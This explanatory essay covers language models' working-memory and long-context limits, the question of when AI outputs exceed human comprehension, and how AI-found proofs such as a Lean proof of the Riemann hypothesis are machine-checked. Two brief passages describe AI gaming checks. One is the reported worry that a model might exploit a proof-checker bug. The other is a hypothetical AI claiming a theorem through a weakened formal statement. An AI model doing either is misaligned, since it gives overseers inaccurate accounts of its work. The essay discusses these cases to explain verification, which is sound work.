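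Outdated information may also partly explain why language models did poorly on a card-sorting task from de Langis and colleagues. The player has to work out from feedback whether to sort by number, colour or shape, and the rule changes without warning. People typically get 70–80% right. The models did much worse, even when prompted to ignore all but the most recent feedback.

An engineer who wants the current strength of a beam should therefore give the model only the latest revision. Leaving out the other 19 works better than telling the model to ignore them.

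### Holding a number without writing it down

Huang and colleagues object that the N-back task leaves the answer in the model's context. This doesn't affect Gong's finding about interference, which concerns how a model uses information that is in its context. Huang and colleagues tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025 on whether they can hold information that isn't written in their context.

In the number-guessing test, the prompt asked the model to think of a number from 1 to 10 and included a ready-made reply saying that it had done so. The researchers asked 200 times whether the number was 1, starting from this same prompt each time, and did the same for 2 through 10. If the model has a number in mind and answers honestly, the ten proportions of "yes" answers should add up to one. For most models the total was close to zero, because they said "no" to nearly everything.

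A total of one would not prove that a model had a number in mind, since a model with no number could reach the same total by saying "yes" at random one time in ten. A version of GPT-4o scored 1.09 for the numbers 1 to 10, but this seems to be a coincidence, because it scored 2.18 for 1 to 3 and 0.08 for 1 to 20. The reply was also ready-made, so the models never had a turn in which to choose, and any choice had to form while they processed someone else's words.

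In another test, the model had to imagine an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant or lighter than a cat. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 trials, and it still did so in 158 trials when every question named the object. Huang and colleagues attribute the 173 failures to the lack of an object in working memory, but most of them must have another cause, such as inconsistent judgements about size and weight.

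A third test used a number trick. The model had to think of four numbers, duplicate them, and then move and remove numbers until two were left. If it followed every step, the two were always the same. Models that answered at once got at most 26% of trials right. *Reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, often did much better on the trick but still mostly failed at number guessing:

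| Reasoning model | Total of "yes" answers (ideal: 1) | Number trick |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.005 | 50% |
| o3-mini | 0.205 | 97% |
| o4-mini | 0.030 | 36% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.005 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.640 | 100% |

Written steps help with the trick because the model can record its four numbers and update the list. The scores may overstate how well the models followed the steps, because a model that simply answers 7 both times also counts as correct. In 50 of o1-mini's 75 correct trials, the answer was 7.

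The results suggest that models of that generation relied on text to hold a choice from one turn to the next. A model can still do short calculations in its activations, as it must whenever it answers a question without writing any steps. When a task is too long for that, the model has to write down its intermediate results, which an evaluator can ask to see.

### Following changes across half a million tokens

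A model may retrieve every fact correctly and still fail to work out their combined effect. Finding the original steel strength in a long project file requires *recall*, but working out which beams are in the bridge after 300 additions, swaps and cancellations requires *state tracking*, because the answer isn't written anywhere in the file.

Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *LEAPS*, tested 30 models on state tracking and on *pattern learning*, which means inferring a rule from many examples. Five leading commercial models got inputs of 512,000 tokens: GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They were nearly perfect at recall. In three of the state-tracking tasks, they were often no better than a simple guess, and sometimes worse:

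| Task | What the model has to work out | Simple guess |
|---|---|---|
| Cups | Where three balls are after many swaps of cups | Random positions |
| Coins | How many coins are in certain piles after additions, removals and swaps | The starting numbers |
| Order book | How many shares a new order would trade, and at what price | The number and price in the order |

The cups task has 100 tables with five cups each, but the question is about only one table. If each swap takes 15 tokens to describe, an input of 512,000 tokens contains about 34,000 swaps, of which about 340 involve that table. Someone with pen and paper could pick these out and follow them one by one, and Yen and colleagues note that people can usually do this task perfectly.

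Small error rates matter over so many steps. A model that follows each swap correctly 99.9% of the time has a 71% chance of getting through 340 of them without a mistake. At 99% per swap, the chance is 3%. The order of the swaps also affects the result, whereas coins can be added and removed in any order without changing the total. When most operations in the coins task were changed to swaps, four models did up to 50% worse on short inputs.

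The researchers told the models not to write code, and limited the reasoning models to about 16,000 tokens of reasoning. Some openly available models tried to write out every swap on every table and ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. Doubling the limit to 32,000 tokens improved results little or not at all. In a pattern-learning task, the answer to each of the first two examples was the last number in the data, and one model treated this as the rule and ignored the rest of the input.

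Results on the three tasks were worse than on the benchmark as a whole. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, each of the five commercial models scored well above the simple guesses on average across the six state-tracking tasks. The models did better on shorter inputs, so dividing up a long history should help.

Tran and Saparov tested whether models could tell if a chain of citations connected two scientific papers. They put descriptions of recent papers and their references into the context window, surrounded by other text. Accuracy across their tasks fell as the chains grew longer. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 83–87% with chains of up to 16 papers and 59% with chains of 32. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 75% with chains of 8 to 54% with chains of 32.

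Adding more unrelated text to the context window had a less certain effect. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 71% to 60% as the context grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with at most 100 questions at each length, a real decline of this size could easily have gone undetected.

Many of the errors came from stopping the search too early. On yes/no questions with long chains, the GPT-5.6 models nearly always answered that there was no connection. Multiple-choice questions, where exactly one of the listed papers was connected, were easier. But when Tran and Saparov added the option "none of these", which was never correct, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy dropped from 68% to 14%, and it wrote only about half as much before answering. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy stayed at 97%.

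This matters to an engineer who asks a model whether any two pages of a design conflict. The engineer can check a reported conflict by looking at the two pages, but an answer of "no conflict" may mean that the model stopped searching early. The engineer can also ask the model to list every steel strength with its page and beam, then check the list for missing entries, which show where the search was incomplete.

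Neither benchmark included GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models, which may do better.

### Tools, notes and teams of agents

Some of these limits matter much less when a model can use tools. Current models can write and run a short program that follows 34,000 cup swaps without an error. Yen and colleagues excluded code because many real tasks don't come as a list of operations. In a long email exchange about the bridge, for instance, a person or a model has to work out whether "let's go back to the earlier beams" is a decision or a suggestion, and which beams it refers to, before a program can apply the change.

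Written notes let a model replace a long history with the current result. For example, a table of the latest strength of each beam contains one number per beam where the full history contains 20, which removes outdated numbers that could interfere with retrieving the current one. Notes can also help a model continue a task that exceeds its context window. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks and improves its outputs using its own notes. Its window holds one million tokens, so it can't use earlier material that is missing from the notes or a summary unless it can reopen the source. If the notes contain a wrong number, the model may use it in every later step without checking the original.

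A team of agents divides the material among several models, each with its own window. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* describes that model as able to delegate work to sub-agents, and TecAdmin reports that Gemini 4 Neon can direct several Gemini 4 Hydrogen models working in parallel. Ten agents with million-token windows can take in ten million tokens in total. Each agent also has fewer competing items in its window. In the attention example, reducing the competing strengths from 50 to 5 raises the weight on "275" from 0.13 to 0.59.

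However, dividing the work can hide a fault that spans two parts. Suppose one agent reads pages 1 to 6 of the footbridge report and another reads pages 7 to 12. If both report only that the steel is strong enough, the lead agent won't detect that one relied on 275 and the other on 355. The agents need to pass on the figures as well as their conclusions, or the lead agent needs to check the original pages.

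### People and models side by side

The table compares an unaided person with a language model that has no tools or notes. The model entries describe general patterns, and how strongly interference affects the newest models is uncertain.

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | About four chunks in working memory | About a million tokens in the context window |
| Persistence | Working memory fades or gives way to new items unless the person rehearses them, though some information reaches long-term memory | Text stays word for word until the session ends or software removes or summarises it, and the weights don't change |
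| Interference | Similar items compete, but the harm from outdated items tends to level off | Similar items compete, and accuracy kept falling as outdated items built up in the 2025 tests |
| Retrieval | People often remember an item but forget where it belongs, and have to reread text they no longer remember | Models can use any earlier token at every step, but may misread the right one, stop searching too early or lose track over many changes |

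## What it means for an output to exceed human comprehension

A language model that can use every page of a long report at once may reach a conclusion that no engineer can follow. The phrase "beyond human comprehension" could refer to any of five problems with such an output, and a solution to one often does not help with the others.

| Obstacle | Test |
|---|---|
| People can't detect the difference that matters | Show people cases that differ only in that respect, with no time limit, and see whether d′ stays near 0 |
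| The output is too long to read | Divide its length by a realistic reading speed and compare the result with the time available |
| Too many parts must be considered together | Explain every part, put them all on one page, and ask how changing one would affect the result |
| The reader lacks a concept | Teach the concept and see whether the reader can now explain the output |
| No human could understand it, even in principle | No experiment is enough, because every possible explanation would have to fail for every possible person |

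The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that to understand something is to "make it fit in your brain" so well that you could work out the result again from the idea behind it.

### Obstacles that people can sometimes remove

Chest X-rays contain information about patients' race that neural networks detect easily but radiologists can hardly detect at all. More time with the images probably wouldn't help radiologists, but an instrument might make the information visible to them. A thermal camera, for example, displays invisible temperature differences as colours that nearly everybody can distinguish. Building such an instrument for X-rays would require knowing what to measure, and nobody has yet worked out exactly what the networks respond to.

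*AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, Head Topics' summary of filmed interviews with mathematicians, describes an extreme case of length. The interviewer asked the mathematicians how they would feel if AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in a form that Lean had checked but nobody could understand. Jordan Ellenberg replied that he would not count 20 billion tokens of Lean code that nobody can read as a proof. Someone who read ordinary prose for eight hours a day for 60 years would get through about 3.3 billion tokens, so reading that code once at that pace would take about six such lifetimes. The interviews took place before Claude proved the hypothesis, in a proof that Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* puts at roughly 17 million lines.

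A long text may still have a short explanation. In October 2026, OpenAI released a 49-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. A few weeks later, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. A half-page version for specialists assumes a great deal of background knowledge, and someone has to understand the long version before they can shorten it.

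People can also divide a long text among several readers. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Buzzard says that some mathematical papers have 20 authors who each understand their own part while nobody understands the whole. Buzzard sees nothing wrong with that. Dividing the footbridge report is riskier, because the fault may be a mismatch between one reader's pages and another's.

When the difficulty is the number of parts to consider together, a well-chosen intermediate quantity can help. A steel column under load may buckle, or bow suddenly sideways, before the steel itself gives way. The stress at which it buckles depends on its length L, the way its ends are held, the shape of its cross-section and the stiffness of the steel. Engineers combine the first three into one number, the *slenderness*:

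λ = KL / r

Here K is 1 if both ends can turn freely and 0.5 if both are fixed, and r measures how far the cross-section spreads out from its centre. In the standard idealised formula, the column buckles at a stress of π²E/λ², where λ is the slenderness and E is the stiffness, about 200,000 megapascals for steel. Take a column 4,000 millimetres long with an r of 40. If its ends can turn, λ is 100 and it buckles at about 197 megapascals, well below the steel's strength of 275. If its ends are fixed, λ is 50 and the buckling stress is about 790, so the steel yields before the column buckles. Thinking in terms of slenderness lets an engineer see why a small symbol on a drawing matters so much, without relating all the variables at once. An AI system could supply a quantity like this along with its answer, if one exists.

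Readers who lack a necessary concept may fail to understand even a few pages, however much time they have. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson*, an interview with a maker of popular mathematics videos, gives the history of one such concept. In the eighteenth century, Joseph-Louis Lagrange noticed that solving polynomial equations is closely related to symmetry, meaning the ways of swapping variables without changing the value of an expression. Évariste Galois later began to turn this insight into a general theory, but reviewers rejected his papers. Joseph Liouville recognised their value and published them in 1846, 14 years after Galois died. Roughly 20 years later, Camille Jordan produced something like modern group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, which undergraduates now learn in a single course. Galois's writing was also unclear and incomplete, so the missing concept was only part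 of his readers' difficulty.

Teaching can supply a missing concept, even one that comes from a machine. Researchers have, for example, taught chess grandmasters ideas taken from an AI system. How much teaching people need depends on the output. Sanderson distinguishes three ways AI might solve a famous problem. It might connect two familiar fields, as a 2026 solution to a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős did by applying a method from probability to a question about whole numbers. Experts could understand that idea from a sentence or two. If the system builds a new theory, readers have to learn the theory first. If it works through an enormous chain of ordinary steps, people may get little from the result until somebody finds the shorter idea inside it.

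### A bad explanation or a lifetime of reading

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, gave two reasons in the Head Topics interviews why people might fail to understand an AI system's proof. The proof may be badly explained, or it may be so complex that nobody could finish reading it in a lifetime. Litt thinks a proof that complex would make mathematicians more confident of something they already strongly believed, but would change little about their lives as mathematicians. If the proof were badly explained, many of them would start deciphering it, and AI could help them.

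Bad writing can look like any of the other obstacles, so it makes sense to rule it out first. OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, is only 166 pages long. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that it had so far been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the solution. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said in the same report that the paper "is not written for humans" but could help the field after serious rewriting. If he is right, the paper is hard to understand mainly because it is poorly explained.

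In *Even more on AI and math*, the blogger aifails describes reading an AI proof that settled one of the blogger's own open problems. The proof was well written on the surface, but it gave little intuition and introduced a lot of notation. It read as if its author had continued through complications that would have led most mathematicians to look for a simpler approach. The blogger thought it would be easier to prove the result again than to understand the AI's proof, though knowing how the problem was resolved did help. This is one person's account of one proof, but it shows that a proof can be competently written and still explain its result poorly.

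In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which asks which features of certain many-dimensional shapes come from smaller shapes described by polynomial equations. The result bears directly on the research of Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, and spared him a number of technical complications, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times article. Kim was glad that somebody had solved the problem but did not know whether anyone understood the proof yet. He told the newspaper that this left everything in a very strange position, as Vedomosti's *FT* (2026) also reports.

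Kim can use the theorem without understanding its proof, just as an engineer can use a table of steel strengths without testing the steel. But he can't apply the idea behind the proof to another problem. He also doesn't say why nobody seems to understand the proof. It had been out for only weeks, and specialists might make quick progress with a better-written version. If they still made no progress with one, the cause would more likely be a missing concept or too many interlocking parts.

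A theorem may have a proof that people can understand even if another of its proofs is beyond them. In Science Friday's *Could AI make mathematicians obsolete*, the mathematician Emily Riehl says that when a proof fails to explain its conclusion, mathematicians look for one that does. This search can take a long time. In 1976, mathematicians proved that four colours are enough for any flat map by using a computer to check a huge number of cases. Terence Tao pointed out in the Head Topics interviews that a conceptually clear proof is still missing 50 years later. There may not be one, but the fact that nobody has found one yet doesn't mean none exists.

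In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis predicts that computer-checked mathematics will split into a layer that people can follow and another, "Mathslop", whose proofs no human has ever understood. This prediction could come true even if each of those proofs were simple enough for someone to understand.

### McGinn's case for closed minds

To show that an explanation is beyond every human mind, one needs an argument about minds in general. The philosopher Colin McGinn offered one in 1989. He called a mind *cognitively closed* to some property if the mind's ways of forming concepts could never lead to a grasp of that property. The argument runs roughly as follows:

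1. Different kinds of mind can form different concepts. A monkey can grasp things that a rat cannot, and people can grasp things that a monkey cannot.
2. The human mind is also a product of evolution, and nothing guarantees that its concepts cover everything that exists.
3. A property can be real, and perfectly natural, even if a certain kind of mind can't form the concept of it.
4. People may therefore be closed to some true explanations.

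McGinn's own candidate for something humans cannot understand is the property of the brain that produces consciousness. People can observe their experiences through introspection, but not the brain producing them, and scientists who examine a brain find an object in space but no experiences. McGinn argued that humans cannot get the concept that connects brain and experience from either source, or by reasoning from them.

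The premises make closure possible, but they don't identify any case of it. Daniel Dennett objected that the comparison with monkeys fails because monkeys can't understand questions about electrons, let alone the answers, while people do understand the questions whose answers are supposed to be closed to them. The objection has some force but isn't decisive. A child can understand the question of why the sky is blue long before understanding the answer, and nothing guarantees that adults can understand the answer to every question they understand.

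The experiments on working memory do not establish McGinn's conclusion, because a limit on what people can hold in mind at once does not necessarily limit what they can learn. Even if people can relate only about four variables at once, they may be able to learn a theory that relates 50, because each chunk can contain smaller chunks. Nobody can picture four-dimensional space, yet a student can calculate distances in it by adding one more squared term under a square root, and can learn to reason about it reliably. This does not refute McGinn, whose argument does not depend on memory limits. Chunking builds on concepts that a person already has or can form, and McGinn claims that some of the necessary concepts are unavailable.

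Chunking also requires a pattern. Suppose a lamp has 20 switches, and somebody tossed a coin for each of the 1,048,576 possible settings to decide whether the lamp lights. A complete description is a table with one bit for each setting. Fewer than one in a thousand such tables have a description that is more than ten bits shorter, because there are too few short descriptions. A computer can store the table in 131 kilobytes and predict the lamp perfectly, which no person could do from memory. But this gives the computer no insight into the lamp that people lack, because there is nothing more to understand. An AI system's output could likewise consist partly of many stored exceptions that nobody can simplify.

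### Accuracy, completeness and opacity

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that advanced AI systems would be unable to explain some of their decisions accurately, and that people would not understand some of the explanations the systems could give. His *On Controllability of AI* (2020) defines a decision as *unexplainable* if no explanation of it is both 100% accurate and comprehensible, and as *incomprehensible* if no human could completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of it.

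One argument for this view uses the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. A memory of three bits has eight states, so it can't distinguish nine programs. The same reasoning applies to people and large models. At 10 bits a second, 16 hours a day for 80 years, a person would take in about 17 billion bits. A model with a trillion weights of 8 bits each contains 8 trillion bits, more than 400 times as many. Nobody could absorb a complete description of such a model, even if the estimate of 10 bits a second is several times too low.

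Whether someone comprehends an output depends on whether the details missing from their explanation would change the conclusion. Engineers understand well enough why a steel beam holds, though none has an account of every atom in it. An argument that an output exceeds human comprehension therefore shows less than it seems to if its definitions require complete accuracy.

Listing the most important causes of an AI system's output sometimes explains little of it. In the earlier example of an adversarial perturbation, 150,000 pixel changes shifted a network's score by 10.5. Each contributed 0.00007, so a list of the 1,000 most important pixels would account for only 0.07 of the 10.5. But one sentence explains how the attack works: it changed every pixel slightly in the direction that raised the score. A person can understand that without knowing any of the network's weights, although it doesn't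 explain why the network had those weights.

Yampolskiy also suggests that the intelligence needed to understand an algorithm is related to the intelligence needed to design it. The relation must be loose, because ordinary students now learn group theory, which took several outstanding mathematicians about a century to create.

In 2009, the philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all the steps that matter to whether its result is justified. The process is *essentially* opaque if human nature makes it impossible for the person ever to know them all. Many large computations are probably essentially opaque to people because they have too many steps.

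An opaque process can still produce an output that people understand. Suppose an AI system tries ten billion footbridge designs and recommends one. An engineer can't inspect them all, but can use the drawings and ordinary mechanics to work out why the recommended one will stand. If the system also reports that no lighter design would be safe, that claim is harder to understand because it depends on the designs the system rejected. The engineer would need a general reason why nothing lighter could work, and the search might not have produced one.

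### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view from McGinn. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that anyone or anything can explain. A large part of the argument comes from the theory of computation:

1. Understanding an explanation is a kind of computation.
2. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.
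3. People are universal in this sense, since a person with pen and paper can follow the steps of any program.
4. Where people are too slow or forgetful, they can use computers to add speed and memory.
5. Whatever an AI system can understand, people can therefore understand too.

A person can follow every step of a computation without understanding the whole. A language model with 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token. A person who did one a second without sleeping would need more than 6,000 years. If the model had been asked whether a bridge was safe, someone who lived long enough to finish could learn that its answer was "safe" and still have no idea why the bridge was safe. John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with the *Chinese room*, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following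 written rules.

A common reply to Searle is that the understanding belongs to the whole system of person, rules and paper. Even if so, this doesn't help Deutsch's conclusion much, because an engineer who has to approve the bridge needs to understand it personally. A defender of Deutsch could answer that people learn by creating their own explanations rather than executing somebody else's program, and that a brain that can run any program could, in principle, reach the state of understanding the bridge. The theorem about universal computers doesn't settle whether it could, because it assumes unlimited memory. If that state needs more memory than a brain has, some of it must stay on paper, and the person is again looking up the parts without grasping how they fit together.

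Deutsch's other argument doesn't depend on pen and paper. He compares the belief that parts of the world are permanently inexplicable with belief in the supernatural, since either can excuse any failure to explain something. That is a good reason not to give up on a hard proof after a few weeks. But it doesn't show that people can understand every explanation, because a limit on human understanding could be as natural as the limit on how fast people can run.

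Time can limit what people learn even if Deutsch is right about what they could learn in principle. Suppose that AI systems develop one new layer of theory each year, that each layer depends on all the earlier ones, and that a person needs two years to learn a layer. After a 40-year career, the person understands 20 layers and the systems have produced 40, even though every layer is learnable. Better teaching could change this, as it did for group theory. If someone found a way to teach each layer in six months, the person could keep up.

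In the Head Topics interviews, Adam Brown of Google DeepMind was hopeful that AI might come to surpass people at interpreting and explaining proofs as well as producing them. He said language models already patiently explain things he doesn't know. Sanderson once expected that mathematicians would be left to explain machine-made proofs, but now thinks AI will probably do this better than most people too. The reader would then depend on the system for both the result and the explanation, and a fluent explanation can be wrong. An engineer with a week to approve the footbridge should therefore test the explanation by using it to predict something new, such as which column would buckle first if the supports were different, and then working out the answer independently.

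## Checking a proof that nobody has understood

An evaluator can sometimes establish that an output is correct even when nobody can explain it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. A day later, no mathematician had read it in full, but the maintainers of the proof assistant Lean and its main library had checked it by computer and certified it correct.

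Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when s is greater than 1. Mathematicians extend the function to nearly all complex numbers s. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis states that its other zeros all have a real part of 1/2. The hypothesis implies a limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. For example, a standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below one million, and the true number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that this error is under 550, and it gives a similar limit for larger numbers.

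According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, Alpöge began serious work on 6 October and made the main breakthrough on 15 November. He says that he set the direction, but that Claude's mathematical ability far exceeded his in the final stage, and that the proof uses techniques he doesn't fully understand.

The proof has 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Just reading each line once, at five seconds a line, would take about 24,000 hours, or 12 working years. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that only one of the files contains any comments.

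Much of this length has little to do with the central idea. According to ITHome, the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof, and the rest builds the tools it needs. Many of these tools are established theories that an ordinary paper could cite in a sentence but that Lean's library lacked. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* reports that Alpöge has also acknowledged that the code contains a lot of unnecessary material.

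### What the kernel does

The part of Lean that decides whether a proof is valid is a small program, the *kernel*. This is a complete Lean proof:

```
theorem step (p q : Prop) (h : p → q) (hp : p) : q := h hp
```

Here p and q are any two statements, h is a proof that p implies q, and hp is a proof of p. The text before `:=` states the theorem, that q follows, and the text after it is the proof, which applies h to hp. The kernel checks that h takes a proof of p and that hp is one, so the result is a proof of q, as the theorem states. If hp proved anything else, the kernel would reject the step.

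Alpöge's proof consists of about 1.5 million definitions and theorems, and the kernel checks each of them in this way, regardless of who or what wrote them. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. Claude could have made many mistakes while searching for the proof, but a single invalid step in the finished version would have stopped the check. Hindustan Times points out that a language model works statistically while the kernel applies fixed rules, so having one computer check another's work is less circular than it sounds.

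### Several checkers

The kernel is also software, so it can have bugs. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that for years people found very few serious ones. In 2026, AI models became good at finding bugs, and the number found rose briefly. Some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of writing the intended proof. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try this unless someone asked it to.

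The usual protection is to export the proof and run it through several checkers written by different people. If two checkers each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting a false proof, and their faults were unrelated, both would accept it one time in a million. But a flaw in Lean's logic would affect both, because both follow the same rules. Breitner therefore built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false statement if ordinary set theory is sound. People still have to trust the hardware and whatever checked that proof.

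Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports the results of several checkers. Nanoda accepted the proof in 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes. Lean4lean accepted all 175,187 files, though five passed only after Sutherland raised its limit on the number of steps. Older versions of two checkers gave no verdict because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof.

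Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, which uses the same family of models that helped find the proof. This would be a serious weakness if the results depended on trusting Claude. However, Sutherland published the exported proof and the commands for checking it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same export. Enter.co describes one rebuild, on a machine with no network connection, that matched all 61.5 billion bytes. The export contains only data, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with the checkers.

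### Axioms and the statement

Every proof starts from axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. If someone added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, the kernel would accept a one-line proof of it. Lean can list the axioms that a theorem depends on, and for Alpöge's proof the list had only the three standard ones:

- `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` makes equivalent objects equal once they have been grouped together, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction.
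- `Classical.choice` lets a proof pick a member of any non-empty collection without saying how.

The company Axiom Math later extended the method to a wider family of zeta functions, and Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that this version adds three outside theorems as axioms. The list matters here because someone still has to check that each axiom matches the published theorem it came from.

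A theorem can also have the right name but the wrong statement. A file could define `RiemannHypothesis` as 1 = 1 and then prove that. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library, more than a year before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have worded the statement to suit the proof. After the release, volunteers put this statement in a file that imported only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same. Sutherland also confirmed that all 8,322 Mathlib files in the build were identical to the official ones, so nobody had changed their definitions.

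### The line a person has to read

Software can confirm that two formal statements are the same, but not that a statement means what people intended. Suppose an AI system reports that it has proved there are infinitely many prime numbers, and provides this:

```
theorem manyPrimes : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n ∨ Nat.Prime p :=
  fun n => ⟨n + 1, Or.inl (Nat.lt_add_one n)⟩
```

The first line is the statement and the second is the proof. The symbol ∨ means "or", so the theorem says that for every number n there is a number p that is larger than n *or* prime. The proof uses n + 1 for p, which is larger than n, so it doesn't need to show that p is prime. The kernel correctly accepts it. The intended theorem needs ∧, which means "and", and is much harder to prove. A person can rely on the kernel to check the second line but has to read the first.

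A formal statement that mistranslates a theorem can also be false. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive integers and n is 3 or more. The faulty version covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but nobody can prove it. A valid proof therefore rules out mistakes that make a statement false, but not mistakes that make it too weak.

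Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is only a line or two long. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. It relies on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which experts have also examined.

Other statements are much longer. Xena reports that formally stating the Hodge conjecture takes more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes about 5,600 lines, and its formal version comes from an AI-written library. Reading those 5,600 lines at five seconds each would take nearly eight hours. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of these definitions carefully.

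A paper can also come with valid Lean code for a different theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena found that in about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper had Lean code could easily assume that the code proved the main result.

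### A hard discovery in five pages

A proof that is hard to find can be short. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. If each page has 500 words, a person could read it in 11 minutes, but a specialist would need much longer to check the argument.

The problem is about *operators*, rules that turn each vector in a space into a vector in the same space while preserving sums and multiples. A subspace is *invariant* if the operator never moves a vector out of it. When a globe turns, its axis stays in place, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. In a complex space with a finite number of dimensions, at least two, every operator has an invariant line because it turns some nonzero vector into a multiple of itself.

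With infinitely many dimensions, there may be no such vector. The operator that turns the sequence (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) into (0, x₁, x₂, …) has none, but it has an invariant subspace, the set of all sequences that begin with 0. An operator is bounded if there is a limit to how much it can stretch a vector. For decades, nobody knew whether every bounded operator on a separable complex Hilbert space, a standard infinite-dimensional space, has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. Claude's paper constructs a bounded operator that has no such subspace. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version also passed computer checkers.

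Five pages of prose can't be compared directly with 17 million lines of Lean, because a formal proof spells out steps that specialists take for granted. But mathematicians can check the short proof themselves as well as by computer, whereas they depended on the computer from the start for the long one.

### The four-colour theorem and surveyability

Mathematicians and philosophers had argued about this kind of dependence since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They listed well over a thousand arrangements of countries and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. For each arrangement, they showed that a still smaller map would also need five colours, which is a contradiction.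 Checking the arrangements took more than 1,000 hours of computer time, and nobody could realistically repeat it by hand.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that a proof in the traditional sense must be *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can check every step. Nobody had done this for the computer's part of the four-color proof. Belief in the theorem therefore rested partly on evidence that the machine and its program were reliable, much as trust in a temperature reading depends on evidence that the thermometer works. Tymoczko accepted the theorem but concluded that doing so changes the meaning of "proof" and brings a kind of experiment into mathematics.

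Tymoczko also imagined Martian mathematicians who have a genius named Simon among them. Simon's results are so reliable that the others begin to accept "Simon says" as a proof. Believing the Riemann hypothesis because Claude said it was true would be a case of "Simon says". Alpöge's release is different because it contains every step, and people can check those steps with programs that don't depend on Claude's reliability.

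Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people survey an argument to find out whether it is a proof, and that being surveyable is not part of what a proof is. On this view, computers gave mathematicians a new way to check proofs without changing what a proof is. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied the same year that traditional proofs also rest on experience. Someone who adds a long column of figures by hand has to assume that they made no mistake, and their only reason for assuming so is their past accuracy.

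The theorem's history supports Detlefsen and Luker, since a reader later found a mistake in the part that people had checked by hand, and Appel and Haken had to repair it. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a formal version of the whole proof in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. After that, people only had to trust a small general-purpose checker instead of programs written for this one theorem, though the proof was no more surveyable than before.

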